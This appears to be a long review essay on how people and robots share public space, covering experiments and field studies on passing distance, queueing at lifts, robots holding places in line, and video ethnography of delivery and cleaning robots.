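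Nahum and colleagues reviewed 34 experiments from 2020 to 2024 and found no agreement on the shape of the space that people want around them. Twenty-five of the experiments took place in laboratories and only one in a real outdoor setting. Twenty-three varied a single factor, although speed, direction, activity and the type of robot probably affect one another. Most participants were young people or students. There is good evidence that people mind a robot coming too close, but it doesn't support using the same distance on every pavement and in every shopping centre.

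### Passing and giving way

When two people's paths cross at an angle, both usually adjust to avoid a collision. The one slightly ahead speeds up a little and goes first, while the other slows down and passes behind. Vassallo and colleagues (2017) replaced one person with a wheeled robot that did not react to the participant. The seven participants mostly let the robot go first, even when they were on course to reach the crossing point before it. In earlier experiments, pairs of people had tended to keep their initial order.

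People may have let the robot go first because they defer to robots, or because they were being careful with a machine that showed no sign of giving way. A follow-up experiment by Vassallo and colleagues (2018) supports the second explanation. When they programmed the robot to adjust its speed and direction as a human walker would, participants behaved much as they do with people. The earlier robot's failure to adjust therefore probably mattered more than the fact that it was a robot. An experiment with a human walker who never gives way would help test this, since people might let that person go first too.

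An operator may find it hard to see the difference between the two robots. The robot that never adjusted still got across the room, because people did all the adjusting. Researchers use the term "accommodation work" for adjustments that people make so that a robot can get through. This robot could score highly on a test that measured only travel time and collisions. A tester would also have to measure how much people slowed down or turned for the robot, and compare this with how much they do so for another pedestrian.

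In a narrow corridor, neither a robot nor a person can take a wider path around the other. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* (2022) began with observations of people squeezing past each other, who turn their bodies and slide sideways. Garcia and colleagues built both movements into a robot and tried different combinations on 23 people, who preferred the robot to turn its body as it passed. Some participants also smiled or nodded at it. Turning frees a little space if the robot is wider than it is deep, and also shows people that it is making way for them. A square delivery robot would gain no space by turning, so an experiment with one could show whether the gesture has any value apart from the space it frees.

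*I Need to Pass Through!* (Fujioka, Liu and Kanda, 2024) presents a way for a robot to show through its movements that it needs someone to let it through a narrow aisle. This resembles a request in Goffman's sense. It is more considerate than driving up to someone's heels and stopping, but the person still has to move, and a shopper reading a label may have the better claim to the space.

Giving people more room than necessary has drawbacks too. Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt were among the first to test passing distances, in *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, with ten people in a corridor. The robot passed 20, 30 or 40 centimetres to their side, and Jafari and colleagues report that people were most comfortable with 40. According to a later review of this work in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), however,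 very wide detours appeared inefficient. On a crowded pavement, a wide detour around one person may also bring the robot too close to somebody else.

People looking at their phones miss most signals. In *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026), 12 graduate students rated a robot that kept a fixed safety margin and one that always moved further aside for a distracted pedestrian. The two moved about equally smoothly by physical measures, but the students rated the second as much smoother and more predictable, probably because it always moved away in the same direction. Twelve students are too few to establish how much room a distracted person needs, but the result shows that people can experience movement as smooth for reasons the robot's own data don't capture.

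These passing experiments support designing robots to coordinate with people, who do better when a robot moves early, moves in a consistent direction and adjusts to them, as pedestrians do for one another. None of the experiments shows that people owe robots the courtesy they owe each other, but designers don't need that result.

### Territory beyond the body

Goffman's territories include much more than the space around a person's body, but experiments with robots have rarely studied the rest. Nahum and colleagues' review-based taxonomy covers the robot's design and speed, the person's age and posture, the type of room and the task. It has no category for the space between two people who are talking, or between a person and the painting they are looking at. This gap is serious because some of the clearest reasons for protecting people from robots concern these spaces.

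The floor in front of a shop is one such territory. *May I Talk about Other Shops Here?* (Satake et al., 2014) models when a robot that promotes one shop intrudes on the space of another. Even if the floor is open to everybody and the robot doesn't block the door, a shopkeeper may feel that it is intruding when it tells customers about a competitor. The offence therefore depends on what the robot is doing as well as where it stands, so a map of distances alone can't predict it. The study concerns a business's claim to space, though, so we can infer little from it about whether a pedestrian would mind a robot in front of a window they were looking into.

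Engineers have already programmed robots to recognise people in conversation and go around them. This shows that robots can follow the rule, but not how much people mind when a robot breaks it. To find out, researchers could repeat the campus experiments by Terwilliger and colleagues, in which two people faced each other across a path, but send a robot between them and record whether they stop talking, step back or lose their place in the conversation.

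Researchers would need to compare the robot with a human walker and a plain motorised cart to learn whether the norm rests on protection or on expectation. The people talking should be members of the public who don't know the experiment's purpose, since actors who have rehearsed a conversation can keep talking through almost any interruption.

A similar experiment could test how long people tolerate a robot blocking their view, and whether they walk around it or wait. Protecting people is already a reason to keep a robot out of their line of sight, but a designer also needs these details. Tall humanoids and low delivery robots would probably give very different results.

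### Which norms carry over

In the table, "carries over" means people respond to a robot roughly as they do to a person. "Changed" means the norm matters with robots but works differently, or that its effect may have another cause. "Untested" means experiments have not yet measured the response in an encounter like those in public places.

| Norm among people | Status with robots | Evidence and main gap |
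|---|---|---|
| Look toward the side you will take | Carries over, at least for some robots | Eyes or a turning head influence which side people choose, but the effect was very weak for Pepper |
| Keep out of others' personal space | Changed | People react to an intrusion by a robot, sometimes more strongly than to one by a person, and the right distance varies with speed, direction and robot |
| Share the work of avoiding a collision | Changed | People tend to let an unresponsive robot go first, but behave much as usual with one that adjusts to them |
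| Briefly acknowledge a stranger | Changed | A glance makes people feel noticed and safer in a corridor, perhaps only because it shows that the robot has detected them |
| Respect the space in front of a shop | Changed | A robot's purpose there matters as well as its position, but the claim belongs to shopkeepers |
| Look away after the glance | Untested | Nobody has compared a passing robot that looks away with one that stares |
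| Don't walk between people who are talking | Untested | Robots can follow the rule, but the cost of breaking it is unknown |
| Don't block somebody's view | Untested | The harm is easy to predict, but not how long people will put up with it |
| Respect belongings that mark a place | Untested | A robot would first have to tell a marker from litter or lost property |

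## Experiments with robots on queues and priority

Goffman counted a turn among the territories of the self, and a robot that uses a lift or a shop counter competes with people for turns. Engineers first worked on getting a robot to wait like everybody else. Nakauchi and Simmons (2002), in *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, described a robot that could find the end of a queue, join it and wait. It located people with stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing two views, and estimated which way each person was facing. It modelled a queue as a chain of people, each standing just outside the personal space of the one in front.

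The direction people face helps a robot recognise a queue, because two friends chatting beside a counter may stand as close together as two people in line. A robot that can't recognise a queue may drive into one, as a cleaning robot did at an airport café in *Walking with Robots* (2026). Even when a robot queues correctly, people may not respect its place. Most experiments on this problem have used lifts.

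### A lift with room for one

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people online to imagine that they lived in a high-rise and were in a hurry with heavy shopping. In a video shot from their point of view, they call the lift, and a humanoid delivery robot about 1.6 metres tall rolls up. The lift has room for only one of them. Participants who let the robot go first had to wait 30 seconds before the study continued.

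Before the encounter, participants read either that the robot would give priority to humans or that it was programmed to be dominant and wouldn't always do so. The robot then said "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and added that it had to deliver the food before it got cold. Participants chose who should go first, and then saw the robot either wait or take the lift, regardless of their choice. The researchers didn't test a robot that was described as dominant but then waited, so there were six groups of 52 to 59 people. Everyone first went through the scene with a robot that made no request.

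| What people had read | Request | What the robot did | Would let it go first without a request | Would let it go first with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is dominant | Polite | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| It gives way | Polite | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| It gives way | Polite | Went first | 34% | 62% |
| It is dominant | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |
| It gives way | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
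| It gives way | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |

When the robot didn't ask, between about a third and a half of people would let it go ahead. They had called the lift before the robot arrived, so letting it go first was a favour and refusing broke no rule. More people in every group agreed once the robot asked, although the rise in one group, from 34% to 50%, was not statistically significant. The robot always asked in the second round and always gave a reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking from that of the reason or of having already met the robot.

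The 83% for the polite robot described as dominant does not differ significantly from the 68% or the 65%. People in that group had also just watched the robot take the lift in the first round, so some may have agreed because they expected it to go first anyway, rather than because they thought it had a right to.

People found the polite robot more acceptable and trustworthy than the commanding one. More people also let the polite robot go first in all three comparisons, by 18, 18 and 6 percentage points, but Babel and colleagues found no significant difference. With fewer than 60 people in each group, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance, so politeness may also get the robot into the lift more often.

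However, politeness did not make up for pushing in. Some people chose to go first, expecting the robot to wait, but it took the lift anyway. They found the robot much less acceptable than people who had agreed to wait. They also reported much more reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. This happened with both the polite robot and the commanding one.

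Afterwards, participants said what they would do if a human courier behaved the same way. In three of the six groups, significantly more people would give way to the courier than to the robot. When the robot was polite and waited, the figures were 86% for the courier and 68% for the robot. They were 72% and 50% when the robot was commanding and waited, and 76% and 56% when it was commanding and went first.

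This comparison is weak. Participants saw the robot but only imagined the courier, and they may have pictured different kinds of people. They had to wait half a minute if they let the robot go first, but only had to tick a box to let the courier go first. People may also want to seem kind to a person, even an imaginary one. Babel and colleagues chose not to film an actor because the actor's age, gender or looks might have influenced the answers. They accept that the comparison has problems and postponed their planned test of it to a later study, which would ideally use many different people as couriers.

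When asked what the robot was to them, 41% of participants chose "machine", 30% "assistant", 16% "tool" and 12% "servant". Three people chose "friend" and two "colleague". Babel and colleagues think this low standing explains why people put themselves first. That is plausible, but people who arrived first with heavy shopping have a good reason to take the lift whatever they think of robots.

### Cutting in, yielding and keeping to the order of arrival

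In *Hey, Robot! Don't Cut in Line*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a real delivery robot and had thirty people, mostly in their twenties, act as both customers and bystanders. As bystanders, they waited at a lift that supposedly could carry only one person or one robot. A researcher steered the robot, a wheeled box 69 centimetres tall with a face on the front.

On a seven-point scale, bystanders rated the robot's acceptability at 4.10 when it cut in, 5.20 when it yielded and 5.31 when it kept to first come, first served. When it cut in, they also found it less sociable and felt that their wait was slower, partly because the robot had delayed them by taking the lift they were waiting for.

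The ratings for yielding and for first come, first served did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that bystanders expect a robot to keep the order of the queue but don't require it to yield. The experiment can't support the second part of this conclusion, because the participant got the lift in both conditions. In the yielding condition, the robot arrived first but let the participant board. In the first come, first served condition, the participant arrived first. The robot never arrived first and took its turn, so the experiment didn't test whether people accept a robot's place in the queue.

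As customers, the same people ordered something through an app and waited in an office. The app showed either a plain progress display or a 35-second video from the robot's viewpoint, in which the robot yielded, cut in or kept to the order of arrival. Participants felt the delivery was faster with any of the videos than with the progress display, although the wait was the same. Their ratings of the three kinds of behaviour did not differ significantly on any measure.

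Kim and colleagues write that both customers and bystanders want robots not to cut in, but their results show this only for bystanders. Customers watched the robot cut ahead of someone and did not clearly think less of the service, though a sample of thirty could miss a small effect. A company that relies on app ratings may therefore never learn that its robots cut in, because the people they delay don't give the ratings.

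People who work alongside robots also care about delay. Kim, Bak and Kim (2024), in *Which Robot Do You Prefer When Boarding an Elevator*, showed videos to 374 office workers who share their workplace with robots. The workers' satisfaction depended on how long the robot took to board and where it stood, but most of all on how competent it seemed. A robot designed to hesitate at the doors as a courtesy could annoy the people inside.

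### Lobbies without a queue

Many lift lobbies have no line for a robot to join. In *Socially Acceptable Robot Navigation Across Dedicated and Shared Infrastructure*, Colombino, Gallo and colleagues analysed about 16 hours of video from the lift lobby of a research laboratory. First come, first served applied only weakly. People drifted toward the middle of the lobby and chose a door when the indicator lights showed which lift was coming. If another lift came first, they hurried across to it and might lose their priority or have to settle it again. A robot that strictly followed the order of arrival would be applying a rule that the people around it don't strictly follow.

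Colombino and colleagues work for the European laboratory of Naver, a Korean technology company that uses delivery robots at its headquarters. They doubt that a robot should imitate how people behave in a lobby, because a robot that seems socially skilled may lead people to expect abilities it doesn't have. In an online study reported in *Exploring machine-like behaviors for socially acceptable robot navigation in elevators* (Gallo, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2022), participants distinguished between robots and people when it came to distance and priority, and preferred machine-like to human-like behaviour.

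The laboratory followed this with an in-person experiment in which a hidden operator controlled the robot (Gallo, Bioche and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating the Integration of Human-Like and Machine-Like Robot Behaviors*). According to NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, participants liked a fixed waiting position because it made the robot visible and predictable, but they also wanted the robot to adapt when the situation changed.

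Racca, Willamowski and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Waiting for the Elevator*, wrote the norms of the lobby as explicit rules so that a robot could choose where to wait. For example, the robot should not stand in front of the doors or block the buttons, and it should wait where it can see into the lift. These rules can conflict, since the best view into a lift is often from in front of its doors. A robot that had to satisfy every rule might have nowhere to stand, while one that averaged each spot's scores on the rules might pick a spot that breaks one rule badly.

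Racca and colleagues asked experts to mark acceptable waiting areas in 125 computer-generated scenes, and trained models on their answers. The experts marked separate areas for a robot that intends to yield and one that intends to go first. The models did better, including on real scenes, when they also received maps of the individual norms, so the written rules were useful even though they couldn't settle every case alone.

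When the laboratory tested a real robot, people could often tell from its position and movement whether it was going to yield. They expected a clearer signal when it claimed priority. They also treated small movements as deliberate, including pauses the robot made only for safety, and sometimes decided to go first after all because of them. The laboratory designed two signals to reduce this confusion. The robot yielded by moving slowly backward with pulsing blue lights, and claimed priority by moving slowly forward with an alert sound and a directional light. Most participants understood both signals. They found the backward movement polite, and thought the forward one saved time but was aggressive and justified only in urgent cases.

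People who often meet a robot may need less explanation and want more courtesy. Knight (2017) had a robotic chair try to get past 28 people, using a different gesture on each trial. After the first trial, how well a gesture communicated was not the best predictor of whether people let the chair through, and they came to prefer politer gestures.

### The person behind the robot

Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, tested whether people consider the person a robot serves when deciding whether to let it go first. They gave 86 people eleven written scenarios in which a robot or a driverless car competed with them for the same thing. Participants rated how likely they were to give it priority, from 0 to 100%. Average ratings for the scenarios ranged from 29% for an empty car looking for the same parking space to 83% for a robot already ahead of them in a food queue.

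Two scenarios appeared again later with a person visible. The car was now full of passengers, and the telepresence robot, which lets a distant user see and speak through it, had someone connected. The likelihood of giving priority rose by about 20 percentage points for the car and 14 for the robot. Babel and colleagues regard the lower ratings without a visible person as a bias, because an empty car may be on its way to collect just as many people.

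That seems a little harsh. Passengers in a full car lose time immediately, whereas an empty car may be serving nobody. Participants also always saw the versions with a visible person second, so they could see what had changed and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The result shows that a visible person affects what people say they would do, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

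Participants disagreed about whether the queue rule covers robots. In the scenario where a delivery robot asked to use the lift first, one man wrote that skipping the line would be unfair "even if it's just a robot". Another wrote, "The robot can wait. I am a human." Earlier studies Babel and colleagues review also conflict. In some, people were less willing to help a robot when they had a competing task, even if the robot's task was more urgent. But in a simulation, people stepped aside for robots on urgent tasks even when this hurt their own performance.

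### Holding a place for somebody else

In September 2015, a robot held Lucy Kelly's place in the queue for a new iPhone at a shop in Sydney. AFP's *Aussie woman sends 'robot' to queue for new iPhone* (2015) describes an iPad on a remote-controlled scooter, which Kelly left outside the shop 27 hours before the phones went on sale. Her face appeared on the screen, and she chatted with the people around it. Colleagues checked on the robot from time to time. It was among the first to enter the shop, and Kelly paid with a credit card stuck to the scooter.

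According to Cult of Mac's *A robot rolls into an Apple Store*, this was a guerrilla marketing stunt. Kelly told AFP that the people in line were "so fabulous", but she was promoting the idea, and people who enjoyed the robot as a novelty might be annoyed by one every week. The case shows that people in a queue can accept a robot, but it is weak evidence that they generally will.

The turn belonged to Kelly because she was the one who wanted a phone. The scooter held her place much as a bag does for the person who left it, except that Kelly could answer her neighbours through the screen all night. The groups that queued in shifts at the Melbourne Cricket Ground still needed somebody there to wait, whereas Kelly did not.

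The people behind Kelly lost no time, since serving her robot took one turn, just as serving her would have. They might still feel it was unfair. One participant in *The Human Behind the Robot* said he would feel "a little cheated" if whoever controlled a robot wasn't waiting there in person. An overnight queue gives scarce goods to people who are willing to give up a night, and Kelly gave up very little. But such a queue already excludes people who work nights, care for small children or can't stand for long, and a robot could give them a chance.

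Letting one person send several robots is much harder to defend. Suppose a bakery has 40 loaves and 40 customers. If five customers each send five robots before it opens, those five get 25 loaves and the other 35 people are left with 15. Even if the bread never runs out, each additional robot makes everyone behind it wait for one more order. Owners also have little reason to send only one robot, because waiting this way takes almost no time or effort on their part.

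Babel and colleagues raise the problem in *The Human Behind the Robot* that if every robot has equal rights, a person who owns more robots may accumulate more rights. A fairer rule would count the people served. Five robots collecting meals for five customers would get five turns, even if one company owned them all, while five robots shopping for one man would get one. But people in the queue can't see whom a robot is serving, so the shop would have to check, perhaps by linking each place to a named order. Customers would then lose some of the anonymity of an ordinary queue.

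### Respecting the queue without a place in it

People may demand that robots respect the queue without granting them a place in it. The evidence that people want robots to respect the queue is fairly good, since they disliked a robot that took their turn, both online and at a real lift. The evidence that they deny robots a place is much weaker. In the online lift experiment, the robot arrived second and asked for a favour, and the real robot never took a turn that it had earned. In the written scenario about a food queue, a robot did come first, and people said they would probably accept its place.

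The 83% figure also has weaknesses. The researchers asked whether people would "accept" the robot's priority in the food queue but whether they would "grant" it in the other scenarios, and accepting somebody's place is easier than giving up one's own. They also only described the scenario. To find out what people do, researchers could have a robot arrive first at a real lift, count how many people board ahead of it, and repeat the test with a human courier and a parked trolley. If people overtook the robot as readily as the trolley, they would not be treating it as having a place in the queue, however much they objected when it overtook them.

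If the asymmetry is real, it fits the idea that people treat robots as nonpersons. The reason for requiring robots not to cut in would then be to protect people, since a person who misses a lift because of a robot loses the same time whether or not they would have waited for the robot. People wait their turn partly because others do the same. Robots don't have to be part of that arrangement, because a building's managers can let an operator use the lift only on condition that its robots wait.

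### Should robots have higher standing?

In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel and colleagues argue that people should treat robots better when competing with them for priority, because overtaking a robot amounts to overtaking the person it serves. They don't claim rights for the robot itself. Bystanders often can't tell whom a robot represents, so one of their proposals is to give every robot the benefit of the doubt. They also suggest that medical robots could have the same right to a clear path as emergency vehicles, and that public campaigns could ask people to imagine that the delivery was for them.

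There is also a practical problem. If everyone in a busy building goes ahead of the robot, it may wait through an entire lunch hour, which delays the people it serves. In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel and colleagues add that viewing robots as inferior could escalate into bullying, such as knocking over delivery robots.

However, the person a robot represents is usually somewhere else and may lose very little by waiting. Getting lunch at a desk a minute late is easier than standing for another minute with a bad hip. The operator can also allow for delays by sending the robot earlier, which a passer-by can't do. Babel and colleagues themselves worry about older people and others who can't stand for long, and think that people should be able to refuse a robot's request without feeling ashamed.

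Higher standing would also benefit companies and disadvantage people who get nothing in return. On pavements, robots may already have too much priority. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) uses the term "robot privilege" for the expectation that people will yield to delivery robots, and *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) found that pedestrians consistently gave way. People can therefore regard a robot as having low standing and still yield to it. Giving every robot the benefit of the doubt would make this worse, since each operator would gain by sending out more robots.

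The case for letting a robot keep its turn is stronger than the case for giving it higher status. A robot that reached the lift first could keep its place because a customer is waiting for the delivery, but it would have no right to ask others to give up theirs. Priority could depend on the task, so a robot carrying urgent medicine would go ahead for the same reason as a nurse carrying it. A hospital could vouch for the urgency, but nobody in an ordinary lobby can check whether a robot's delivery is urgent.

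Some deliveries matter a great deal without being emergencies. One robot may be bringing groceries to a woman who can't leave her flat, while another brings a snack to a man who didn't feel like walking to the shop. A sign explaining this on the first robot might persuade people to let it go ahead, but it would also reveal to others in the building that she is disabled.

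## Field studies of robots at work in public

Most people who met a robot in the lift and corridor experiments knew that a researcher was interested in how they dealt with it. Field researchers watch people who come across working robots while busy with something else, such as airport passengers who meet a floor scrubber on the way to their gate. They see situations that experimenters did not think to set up.

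### How video ethnography works

Ethnographers study people by spending time where those people live or work. In video ethnography they also film, because pedestrians adjust to one another in a second or less, too fast for anyone to take notes. The researchers follow a robot with one or more cameras and pick out short clips from the footage. They replay each clip many times, often in a group, and write down who looked, slowed or stepped aside, and in what order.

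The meaning of a movement can depend on what came before it. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) describe a video of a window cleaner on an English street who noticed a delivery robot coming, stopped work and made room for it. A person would have hurried through the gap, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and then gave it a little kick. Anyone who saw only the kick might count it as an attack.

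Video of this kind can't show how often something happens. The researchers film for a few hours and choose instructive clips, so ten clips of people stepping aside don't mean that most people step aside. Such video is also weak evidence about causes, since nobody films the same people on the same pavement without the robot. The camera may draw attention to the robot, and a viewer can't tell how familiar a passer-by is with such robots. But a single clear clip does prove that something can happen, which makes it worth testing for.

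### Cleaning robots in an airport

For *Walking with Robots*, Barry Brown, Hannah Pelikan and Mathias Broth recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots in a large European airport. The robots, one chest-high and the other hip-high, were doing their normal daytime work in areas full of passengers. The researchers picked out 40 clips in which something went wrong, went unusually smoothly or seemed typical. They then transcribed 22 shorter clips of ten seconds to a minute each.

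In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are walking across a hall, close together but not in the same party. A robot is crossing ahead of them. If it kept going, it would probably be out of the way before they arrived, but it stops in the middle of their path. Both parties stop too. When the robot hasn't moved after a few seconds, they start to walk around it, one on each side. Then the robot sets off again, into the new path of the mother and child. She pulls the child along almost at a run to get past, and the robot turns slightly toward them as they go. The couple look back and stare.

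Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a name that comes from earlier research on driverless cars and is unrelated to the theorem in computing. A pedestrian who stops for somebody is offering to let them go first, and the other person accepts by walking on. The passengers took the robot's stop as an offer of this kind, or gave up waiting to find out, but the robot wasn't yielding to anyone. In Goffman's terms, the two sides never reached the establishment point, when both know what each will do.

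Another clip comes from a camera on top of the robot. Three people are queuing at a café, and the robot heads for the small gap between the first and the second. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back, which opens a path. The robot stops anyway and wiggles while all three stare at it. The second person makes even more room. The robot's steering wheel spins fully right, then fully left. Finally, the robot turns away and goes around the queue, so the third person has to move too.

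The people in the queue made room, as they would have for somebody who asked to get through. A person would have gone through the gap, or apologised and gone around, but the robot didn't use the gap, which led only to the café counter. Nobody seems to have lost a turn, but only because the people in the queue kept track of the order themselves as they moved.

The gate clip shows that the right behaviour can change within minutes, so that movements that were harmless start to obstruct people. A robot is sweeping the floor around a closed gate without bothering anyone. When a plane arrives and its passengers stream out through the gate, the robot drives into the crowd and gets stuck behind a luggage trolley, blocking their way. The cleaning supervisor eventually has to drive it away by hand.

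A robot went back and forth outside a busy toilet, about a metre from the doors, while eight people waited or went in. It steered between a couple and the bags at their feet, and they had to snatch the bags out of its way. Then it stopped in front of the door. Goffman would have called the bags possessional territory. Any passer-by could see whose they were, but the robot presumably detected them only as obstacles with a gap beside them.

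Brown and colleagues draw three "strong concepts" from the clips, meaning ideas more general than a single example but specific enough to help a designer. Sequentiality of movement means that each move is a response to the last one and a cue for the next. If a robot stops and people start walking around it, it should therefore account for their new path before it moves again. Membership categorisation means recognising what people are to one another, such as members of a family or a queue. Scenic intelligibility, a term from the sociologist Lena Jayyusi, means that people can see at a glance what a place is for and what is going on there. For example, a row of people outside a toilet are obviously waiting for it or for somebody inside.

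The concepts describe the problems well, but Brown and colleagues leave others to turn them into engineering. Some of that may be easier than it sounds, because a robot doesn't need to understand air travel to avoid a crowded gate if the airport sends it the arrival times. The cleaners also already prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates tend to be quieter. Categorisation is riskier. Brown and colleagues want robots to distinguish kinds of people and specific roles as well as groups and queues. A robot can recognise that three people form a queue without judging whether they belong there, but one that sorts individuals by appearance could repeat the judgements about who belongs in a place that make security robots worrying.

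These problems may have been minor. The robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the airport considered the machines a success. Brown and colleagues argue that people in public places cope well with disruption, which hides the burden on them, and that small frustrations add up as robots multiply. They also point out that the cleaners had taken on the extra job of watching and rescuing the robots. These points are reasonable, but six hours in one airport can't show how large the burden is. A cleaner on a ride-on machine might also annoy people outside a toilet, and the researchers didn't film one for comparison.

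### How delivery robots get through

Pelikan and colleagues studied Starship's delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton in England, where the service started in 2018 and 2020, respectively. On three days between August 2022 and March 2023, two of them followed robots through the streets, sometimes ordering a coffee so that they could film the whole trip. Pelikan also spent a week observing robots in Tallinn, Estonia. The paper reports about 12 hours of video in total, while a later paper from the same fieldwork reports about six, perhaps because two cameras were running at once.

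People seldom looked at the robots for long or spoke to them, but they constantly moved to make room for them. Two pedestrians walking side by side dropped into single file and squeezed past a lamp post along the kerb. Another, caught between a robot and a post, twisted sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. When a robot approached a restaurant worker who was putting out traffic cones around an open basement door, he pulled his trolley in several times and waited for the robot to pass before placing a cone.

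All of this is accommodation work, and Pelikan and colleagues conclude that people on the street effectively "grant passage" to the robots. A delivery that looks autonomous in the customer's app depends on strangers making room for the robot, including people trying to do their own jobs. The researchers add that accommodating a robot doesn't imply accepting it.

A later paper by Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, describes several encounters in more detail. (This is Stuart Reeves, not the co-author of *The Media Equation*.) In one, a pedestrian with a shopping bag walks a few metres behind a robot for about twelve seconds. The robot slows, drifts to the left and then brakes so hard that its back wheels leave the ground. The pedestrian stops abruptly, with one arm out for balance, and steps to the left to overtake, but the robot starts moving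 again. Nothing on the street explains the stop, and the robot gives no sign of why it braked.

On a wide pavement outside a grocery shop, a robot drives straight at three people walking together. They spread into an arc, pass around it and close up again. By convention, a lone walker usually goes around a group, but here the group goes around the robot. On a narrower stretch, somebody pushing a buggy moves close to the shop fronts to let a robot by. The robot, which has just gone around some bin bags, keeps coming across the pavement. The person with the buggy has to stop completely and puffs out their cheeks in exasperation.

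That expression is useful evidence because it suggests that the person expected to go first and minded not doing so. People usually accommodate robots without showing such a reaction. Reeves and colleagues think that in this culture a person with a buggy would normally have priority where space is tight. They also suggest that the look may show that the person realises a robot does not understand such priorities.

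The halting problem took a different form at the entrance to a shopping centre, where a robot braked because a pedestrian walked quickly across its path. A second pedestrian, who had stopped to let the robot go by, took the braking as an invitation and set off, but the robot started moving too. Everyone nearby can see that a robot has stopped, but not whom it has stopped for. People usually make this clear with a look or a small wave to one person.

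Reeves and colleagues conclude that "collaboration" is the wrong word for these encounters, because people do nearly all the adjusting. This doesn't show that people defer to robots because they are robots, and neither does the laboratory experiment with an unresponsive robot.

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin spent a week in each of two Seoul districts, walking with delivery robots throughout the robots' working day. The robots had been there for more than a year. They rarely moved aside for anyone, and when somebody was in the way they sounded a car horn or played a recording of a polite female voice asking for room. They did this only for people, not for advertising banners, parcels, dogs or other robots.

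Responses varied with the place and time of day. In a crowded central district, people walked fast, often on the phone, and had many near-collisions with the knee-high robots. In a quieter district on the edge of the city, people stopped to watch. Office workers on their way to lunch complained that a robot was in the way, while those coming back sometimes patted one and said, "Oh, it's here again!" Cheon and Shin describe their findings as partial because their paper is mainly about the method. Still, the difference between reactions before and after lunch suggests that surveying the public at only one time of day could give misleading results.

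Some researchers deliberately provoke conflicts between robots and pedestrians. Vroon, Rusak and Kortuem (2020), in *Context-Confrontation*, doubt that familiar norms such as keeping a set distance cover what happens when both are moving, so they send out a robot that ignores people and see which conflicts appear. This works like a breaching experiment in which the robot breaks the rule. When they tried it with a remote-controlled robot on pavements in Delft, in the Netherlands, people had to get out of its way, but they generally watched it, photographed it or avoided it.

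### Counting who moves

To find out how many people adjust to a robot, researchers have to code everyone who passes, not just the interesting cases. A team filmed two cleaning robots in an underground passage in Ulm, Germany, for two days in August 2023 and coded 498 pedestrians from about two hours of the footage. Of these, 91% looked at the robot and 55% changed direction. Nearly all who changed direction began to do so more than 1.2 metres away.

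The larger robot, about a metre wide and one and a half metres tall, caused more people to turn than the smaller one (64% compared with 48%). More people also turned when the robots drove in a rectangular pattern, with frequent tight turns, than when they drove in circles (61% compared with 48%). The 38 people who were looking at phones did not differ significantly from the rest, but with so few people, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

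These figures are better evidence than a handful of clips, but they have problems. A second person coded 12% of the data, and the two coders agreed only moderately better than chance about who had changed direction. The team also didn't film the passage without a robot, and people don't always walk straight through an underpass even when no robot is there. The comparison between robots is therefore more informative than the 55%, though the larger robot also took up more of the floor and looked and sounded different.

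In an earlier study (2022), Babel and colleagues analysed video of one of these cleaning robots in a train station. Most pedestrians noticed it, about a third ignored it, and only a quarter changed their speed or direction to avoid it. The station offered less room to go around the robot, which may explain part of the difference. The definitions probably explain some of it too, because someone who veers slightly without showing any interest has changed direction by one definition and ignored the robot by the other.

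### What it means to ignore a robot

Abe and Colombino (2024), in *Encounters with indoor delivery robots*, used classical sociology of non-verbal behaviour to analyse video from an office building with a fleet of delivery robots. They looked at how people routinely acknowledge others in shared spaces and make their own presence known. On closer analysis, they found "very little mutual engagement", although people often seemed at first glance to treat the robots as social agents. They attribute the low engagement to the robots' limited bodily and social presence.

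This is compatible with the English studies, in which people adjusted to robots all the time, because almost all the adjusting there was done by the people. A pedestrian can go to great trouble to get around a robot, as with a puddle, without exchanging anything with it. We therefore can't tell from how often people move aside whether they regard the robot as somebody who is present.

Someone who walks past a robot without looking at it might be showing it civil inattention, as they would a stranger. They might be giving it nonperson treatment, ignoring it although they know it could notice them. Or they might be indifferent to it, as most people are to a litter bin. Researchers can't distinguish these from gaze alone, so they have to look at what else people do.

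Staring is the best evidence that people don't extend civil inattention to robots. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of bystanders and a robot on city streets, reports that for much of the time most passers-by walked past without noticing the robot. Most of those who noticed it stared as they passed, turning their heads to keep it in sight. People queuing in the airport café stared too. In Seoul, people fiddled with the robots' antennas, and some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. Few people would look at a human courier for that long, and hardly anyone would open the courier's bag.

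Nonperson treatment is harder to distinguish from indifference. Guests who ignored a servant knew that the servant could hear them. People sometimes talk to delivery robots as if the robots could hear, as the window cleaner did, and a woman handing out flyers in Seoul told one to "move along quickly". But this does not show that they believed the robots could hear, since people also talk to cars that won't start.

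*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes field studies in which hidden operators steered a robotic rubbish bin around a public place. Many people actively ignored the bin if they didn't want it to approach. They behaved like airport passengers who avoid eye contact so that a stranger won't start a conversation, which makes sense only if the robot might take a look as an invitation. The bin was there to offer people a service, whereas a delivery robot needs only room from passers-by, so people may have different reasons for ignoring different robots.

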